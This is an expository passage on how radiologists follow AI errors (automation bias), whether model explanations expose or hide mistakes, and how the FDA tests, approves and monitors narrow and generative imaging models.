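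False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy mammograms that the detector flagged, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The tool shows a suspicion score from 0 to 100 with each mark, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example of a normal mammogram with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Low scores like these may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the patient. The test shows how readers respond to detector errors, but it contained far more of them than ordinary screening would, so it doesn't show how often readers encounter them in practice.

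False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without a narrow detector's marks. When the marks were false, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the marks. Very experienced readers gave that rating equally often either way.

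*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

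Counting only wrong diagnoses can understate the effect of AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw misleading risk estimates for breast patients. Even when they categorized the image correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time.

Restricting a model's possible outputs doesn't ensure that people will catch its mistakes. The Lunit detector's misses are a very simple kind of error, yet experienced readers still followed many of them.

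### Editing a draft

A radiologist who edits a draft report has more to check than one who sees a flag. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had three readers report 20 chest CT scans by editing either a standard template prefilled with normal findings or a simulated AI draft. Half of the AI drafts contained one to three planted errors. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the AI drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI drafts cut median reporting time by 24%.

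The study doesn't report how many of the planted errors the readers caught, and its design made some of them easier to find. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, so the drafts without planted errors were probably better than a real model's. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which draws attention to an invented nodule but not to one the draft left out. Four of the researchers work for a radiology AI company.

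*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of AI drafts in routine practice at 12 American hospitals. Radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 X-ray studies and took 15.5% less time per report. Peers who reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts found no difference in accuracy or types of error. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of an equal number written before the drafts were available.

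The radiologists clearly edited the drafts rather than just signing them. Their changes equaled 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest film and 63% for other X-rays. But some of those changes were probably stylistic, and an error is corrected later only if somebody notices it. The peer review could also have missed a small increase in serious errors.

Huang and colleagues separately tested whether the drafts could flag unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. The system flagged 24 of the 33 in the radiologists' final reports. In the other nine cases, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so the drafts mostly missed subtle cases. Because the radiologists' reports served as the answer key, these figures would not include a pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist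 missed.

How much harm automation bias does depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how often people follow it:

share of readings harmed = share of wrong suggestions × share of those that mislead the reader

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports how often a broad medical model was wrong and how often its errors misled the pathologists who used it for several diagnostic tasks. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, or about 0.2% of all readings, the pathologist adopted the error and did worse as a result. The experiments with planted errors show much higher rates, partly because they make the machine wrong so often. A hospital needs to know both how often the model is wrong and how often clinicians adopt its errors, and it can't measure the second by testing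 the model alone.

### Do explanations expose errors or hide them?

A model that writes text can give reasons for its answer. If the reasons are bad, a doctor may notice and reject the answer. But fluent reasons may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the second possibility plausible but says none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who weren't specialist radiologists. Each X-ray came with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, which was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the model, or with both. All the suggestions came from the same image classifier, so the experiment isolates the effect of presentation from the quality of the model.

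When the model's suggestion was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Written explanations did the most harm when they were mostly accurate, making people 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than if they saw no explanation. Participants liked the written explanations best and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. When right and wrong suggestions were counted together, participants had similar accuracy with all four formats.

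Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reached the more favourable conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

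Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% when they saw little or no explanation, so the reasoning didn't help them reject more errors. Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the formats were all correct or all wrong, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant.

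Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did worst, following GPT-4's wrong first choice 63.3% to 80.0% of the time, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. With only 20 cases, each rate depends on a handful of GPT-4's mistakes.

An AI's cited sources can also give false reassurance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians written questions, without images, and then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it 92% of the time if they thought the sources didn't support the AI, but only 34.8% of the time if they thought at least one source did. The 34.8% comes from just 23 decisions, and some physicians may have judged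 the sources supportive because the AI's answer had already persuaded them.

Heatmaps look more promising because they direct the radiologist back to the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment where six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice. The researchers had altered 30% of the advice to be wrong by one category. The radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered advice without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The heatmaps always came in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also altered the advice after the model had produced it. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, radiologists could have spotted the planted errors because the heatmap didn't match the advice, but they wouldn't have that clue when the model itself made the mistake.

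On this evidence, written explanations alone do little to help readers catch a wrong answer, and they can make it more persuasive when most of the explanation is true. This is a particular risk with generalist models that write reports, because a report can describe nine features of a film correctly and still get the diagnosis wrong. None of these experiments gave the same readers both a narrow detector's flag and a generalist's full report on the same films, so they can't show which model's errors people catch more often.

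The heatmap paper suggests having radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's, but its results give this limited support. When the advice appeared only after a first reading, radiologists still changed a correct answer to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed it when it came first. For drafted reports, reading the scan first would also use up much of the time the draft saves.

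## Testing, approving and restricting models with many uses

Readers often follow a model's mistakes, so patients also depend on how well the model was tested before the hospital installed it. In the United States, a company that sells software for analysing medical images has to state the software's intended use, meaning the images, patients, findings and users it is for. The FDA then reviews the evidence for that use. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and test performance.

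A precise intended use determines most of a test's design, including whom to recruit, which films to collect and which answers to count. ChestView US, a chest X-ray detector, is for front and side views of patients who have symptoms such as cough or pain, or a suspected chest problem. It draws boxes, each with one of four labels, and radiologists and emergency doctors consult it while they read the film. Innolitics lists a study of 240 cases with both kinds of reader, in which the difference in AUC was 0.057 for radiologists and 0.158 for emergency doctors.

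### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model gets through n test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 cases without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. If one case fails, it takes about 474 cases to show the same thing. Even a good model that fails on 0.5% of cases has just a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

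Getting the same assurance for every combination of five scanner makers and four patient groups would take 6,000 cases for one finding, or 300 for each of the 20 combinations, and 180,000 for thirty findings. If "failure" means missing the disease, all of those cases must be positive. At a rate of 20 pneumothoraces per 1,000 films, testers would have to go through about 300,000 films to find 6,000. Developers usually pick positive cases from archives instead, which is quicker but changes the mix of patients.

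This multiplication isn't possible for free text, because nobody has a complete list of what a report might say. The FDA has acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The answers also get harder to check. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and colleagues give the example of a model that combines tissue slides, CT scans and medical literature to recommend a cancer treatment (CLP Magazine). One pathologist can check a tumour classification, but checking this recommendation would need a panel of radiologists, pathologists and oncologists.

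### Eleven findings from 1,769 scans

The figure of 180,000 is based on separate scans for each finding, but in practice findings can share them. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a product that Aidoc, the company behind BriefCase, fine-tuned from a foundation model to flag 11 urgent findings on CT scans of the body, from appendicitis to pelvic fracture. The FDA record describes a test with 280 cases for each finding, about half of them positive. The 3,080 cases came from 1,769 scans, because a scan that shows appendicitis can also serve as a negative case for liver injury. A second FDA record, from March, covers four more findings, including pneumothorax, with 1,120 cases from 772 scans.

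These tests were also much less strict than a 1% failure rate would require. Aidoc's goals were an AUC above 0.95, and sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Across the first 11 findings, sensitivity ranged from 94.0% to 99.3% and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. Sensitivity was lowest for kidney stones that block the flow of urine. That test had 150 positive cases, so the true miss rate for those stones could be from about 3% to 11%.

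The uncertainty is greater for any one make of scanner. Only 50 of the 280 kidney-stone cases came from Siemens machines. If 27 of those showed a stone, in line with the overall share, a product that caught all 27 could still miss about 10% of stones on Siemens scans in wider use. The record gives the number of scans from each maker but not the accuracy for each.

Testing findings one at a time also doesn't show how often a scan gets at least one false flag, which matters to the radiologist. Multiplying the 11 specificities gives 0.76, so if false alarms on different findings were unrelated, about 24% of scans with none of the 11 conditions would get at least one. If the false alarms all fell on the same scans, the figure could be as low as 4.3%. A hospital can't work out the actual rate from the separate results, but it can measure it.

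### Can results on one finding count towards another?

Using the same scans to test several findings means fewer scans to collect, but experts still have to label every scan for every finding. Testers could reduce the work further by applying what they learn from one combination of scanner and patient group to others. For instance, if they assumed that scanner and patient group affect accuracy separately, 1,500 cases spread evenly over the 20 combinations would be enough for one finding, because they include 300 from each scanner maker and 375 from each patient group. Thirty findings would need 45,000 cases instead of 180,000, or fewer if findings shared scans. But each combination would have only 75 cases, so a failure rate of up to 4% in, say, very large patients on one maker's scanner could go unnoticed.

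Testers could also pool related findings. A torn liver and a torn spleen look alike on CT, and if the same encoder serves both, good results on one are some evidence about the other. Pooling is the best reply to the arithmetic, and it probably works for failures with a common cause, such as a blurred scan.

Pooling evidence across findings is riskier when a model has learned some findings and not others. Two of the vision-language models described earlier identified none of 432 pneumothoraces, a failure that was not apparent from their average scores. Developers can check whether pooling is safe by using the results on some findings to predict accuracy on another, then testing that one in full. If the predictions are repeatedly wrong, each finding needs its own evidence.

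In April 2026, the FDA rejected a much bolder kind of sharing, in which a company's clearance for one product would exempt its later products of the same type from 510(k) review. Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, had petitioned for this exemption for some radiology software. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would let in entirely new products, including ones with a new design, and noted that foundation models can take on many tasks with little extra training. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the FDA's reply that a clearance may not even show that a company is good at the processes behind the cleared product, let alone those that future products would need. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency was also concerned about variable performance, false results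 and the limits of monitoring after sale.

### Cleared, designated and unreviewed products

So far, the FDA has been willing to clear broad models in products with narrow uses. Aidoc's two CT products flag a short list of findings, and DeepHealth's Chest XRay, cleared in September 2026, covers four categories of finding. Imaging Technology News reports that a European version built on the same model as Chest XRay already analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

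The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, and none of them was generative. Products that draft reports have so far received only breakthrough designations, Aidoc's First Read in June and one from Harrison.ai in November. A designation lets the FDA give a product's later application priority. A company requests it separately from any application to sell the product, and NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023) stresses that it does not lower the standard for safety or benefit.

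*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's own announcement, says that the product is for investigational use only and that just 16% of breakthrough devices have ever reached the market. In a pilot study, showing radiologists a draft report cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test on 14 urgent findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The drafts missed the other 37% too, and neither figure measures how often they reported abnormalities that weren't there.

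General-purpose chatbots mostly don't go through this process. They don't currently fall under the FDA's oversight, MedTech Dive reports, although many will accept an X-ray. Intended use is a legal concept that restricts a product only if the company claims a medical purpose or builds the limits into the software.

AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes an expert who says that any software that analyses images directly remains a regulated device. The expert adds that the new guidance could affect software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis. The same language model might therefore need clearance to describe an image but face lighter rules for writing the conclusion of the same report.

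### Examining software as if it were a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is the agency's fullest statement on the subject, but it is neither guidance nor a proposal and sets no expectations for evidence.

The main idea is to test competence, as medical schools and licensing boards do, instead of trying to cover every input. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes two stages. The first is an exam on clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance across different populations. The second is a trial on real cases, which might use old records or run the device silently alongside doctors. The company would have to test the finished product, not just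 the underlying foundation model.

The approach assumes that a test-taker who answers a sample of questions correctly also knows the related material. This is usually true of doctors, but less reliably true of models. GPT-5 answered most of the JAMA case questions correctly without seeing the images, so a high mark on a similar exam could be weak evidence that it can read a scan. An exam for imaging software would at least need versions of each question with the image removed or swapped.

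The FDA also suggests comparing a device with a typical doctor, but the test would still not be small. Yi and colleagues put the error rate in radiology reports at 3% to 5%. Showing that a model's rate is below 4% takes 75 reports without an error, and a model that errs on 2% of reports has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test could allow for some errors, but somebody would have to decide beforehand which errors count. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) makes the related criticism that the FDA does not explain how a company should set the standard that a device with varied outputs has to meet.

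Riskier functions would face stricter tests. The FDA would place each function on a grid, with one axis for how much the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and the other for how serious the consequences of an error could be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't say how much testing each part of the grid requires. Software that writes imaging reports is also hard to place on the grid, because the same report can cover both a healed rib and a collapsed lung.

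The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly ties the assessment of a product to the purpose its manufacturer states. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes medical AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, and requires human oversight and monitoring after sale. Neither law settles how to test a product whose purpose is to describe whatever an image shows.

### Making a broad model narrow again

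Developers can build a broad model and then restrict what it does in the hospital. Aidoc's CT product combines several restrictions, and each makes different failures easier to foresee or contain.

| Restriction | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of flags | Testers can list the kinds of error | Which scans will go wrong |
| Separate test for each finding | Average accuracy on each is known | Accuracy on one scanner or patient group |
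| Limits on age and type of scan | The software can refuse some unsuitable scans | Scans that look suitable but aren't |
| Locked version | Answers don't drift by themselves | Patients and machines still change |
| Flags only, with a radiologist reading every scan | A missed finding gets a second chance | Readers may trust the lack of a flag |

Together these restrictions make a model with many uses limited and testable in most of the ways a narrow tool is. They don't reveal the pattern of failures within a task, but neither does making a tool narrow from the start. The separate tests also don't show whether a weakness in the shared encoder makes several flags fail together.

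A fixed list of categories can still include an open-ended one. Innolitics describes a chest X-ray detector with a locked algorithm that sorts suspicious areas into lung, pleura, bone, the central chest, hardware and "other". Testers can count errors in the first five categories fairly easily, but they have to decide what belongs in "other" before they can test it.

Restricting a model also reduces its benefit. Yi and colleagues cite a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the reading queue cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only sent a notification. Aidoc's product sends notifications and leaves the normal queue in place, which is safer for patients whose scans it wrongly fails to flag but probably slower for those whose scans it flags.

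Coverage grows slowly as well. Qure.ai, which makes software for X-rays and CT, had clearance for 26 uses across nine products in February 2026, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). At 280 cases per finding, testing all 366 of Pillar-0's findings would take 102,480 labelled cases, even if many shared scans. A hospital that buys a model for its breadth may wait years for the full range of findings.

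Locked models eventually need updates, and a new version normally requires a new review. US law now allows an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes in advance what it will change and how it will check the result. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This suits a detector whose developers plan to retrain it on images from more scanners. Such a plan is harder to write for a product built on another company's foundation model, which that company may change for its own reasons. The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls device makers could use to detect such changes. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite.

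### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Monitoring works well for common findings. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest films a year and 1,000 show a pneumothorax. If a detector's sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%, misses rise from about one a week to three, and staff who learn the right diagnoses could notice the change within a couple of months. For a condition that appears on one film in 10,000, the same fall raises misses from one every four years to three every four years. No single hospital would notice that, and even a group of 50 would need months. The broader the model, the more of its findings are this rare, and testers also have the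 fewest cases of these findings before sale.

Yi and colleagues describe a program that monitors other models for falling accuracy. It detected declines of up to 40.6% in 8 of 18 image classifiers, and automatic retraining brought them back to within 2% of their original performance. Those models gave fixed answers, which a program can compare with labels. Retraining also creates a new version of a model, so a hospital that retrained a locked product would undo one of the restrictions unless a change control plan allowed it.

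There is no settled answer on who should do this work. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but don't always do so. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after sale, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Records of use

The strongest evidence is for a narrow task, breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than two radiologists working without it, who detected 73.8%.

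The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, so it could include some that both the software and the radiologists had missed. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. That uncertainty matters because sensitivity can rise even if the number of later cancers doesn't fall. If screening finds 74 cancers and 26 appear afterwards, sensitivity is 74%. If AI finds 33 more that would never have caused symptoms, and 26 still appear afterwards, sensitivity is 107/133, or about 80%. The Swedish result is therefore good evidence that the software safely finds more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents late diagnoses.

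The trial measured accuracy, not whether anyone could predict the errors. But its results included the combined effect of the software's mistakes and the readers' tendency to follow them, which laboratory experiments with planted errors can't measure. Such a trial was possible because it involved one disease and one main question. A trial of a model that writes reports would need to follow patients for many conditions, some of which only a handful of patients would have.

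There is much less evidence on report-writing models. A September 2026 review by Yi and colleagues describes the evidence for these models and for imaging agents as nearly all retrospective and from single centres. One review they cite found 20 studies of AI agents in clinical medicine, none of them a multicentre prospective trial. The study of drafted reports at 12 American hospitals is one of the better examples because radiologists used the drafts in routine work, but it didn't assign patients at random or include a narrow tool for comparison.

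Recalls are weak evidence about which kind is safer. RAPS reports on a study of 75 breakthrough devices of all kinds that had reached the market. Companies had recalled nine of them, after an average of 2.4 years on sale, and 41.3% of the follow-up studies the FDA had required were running late. Until the FDA authorises a generative imaging device, there can be no recall record for one to compare with that of narrow tools.

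Companies' incident counts need similar care. Harrison.ai says its software has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported. By the rule of three, that would put the rate below about one in 5 million, but only if every incident had been noticed and reported. If the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule, the cancer may be found a year later, and nobody may think to check the software's earlier output.
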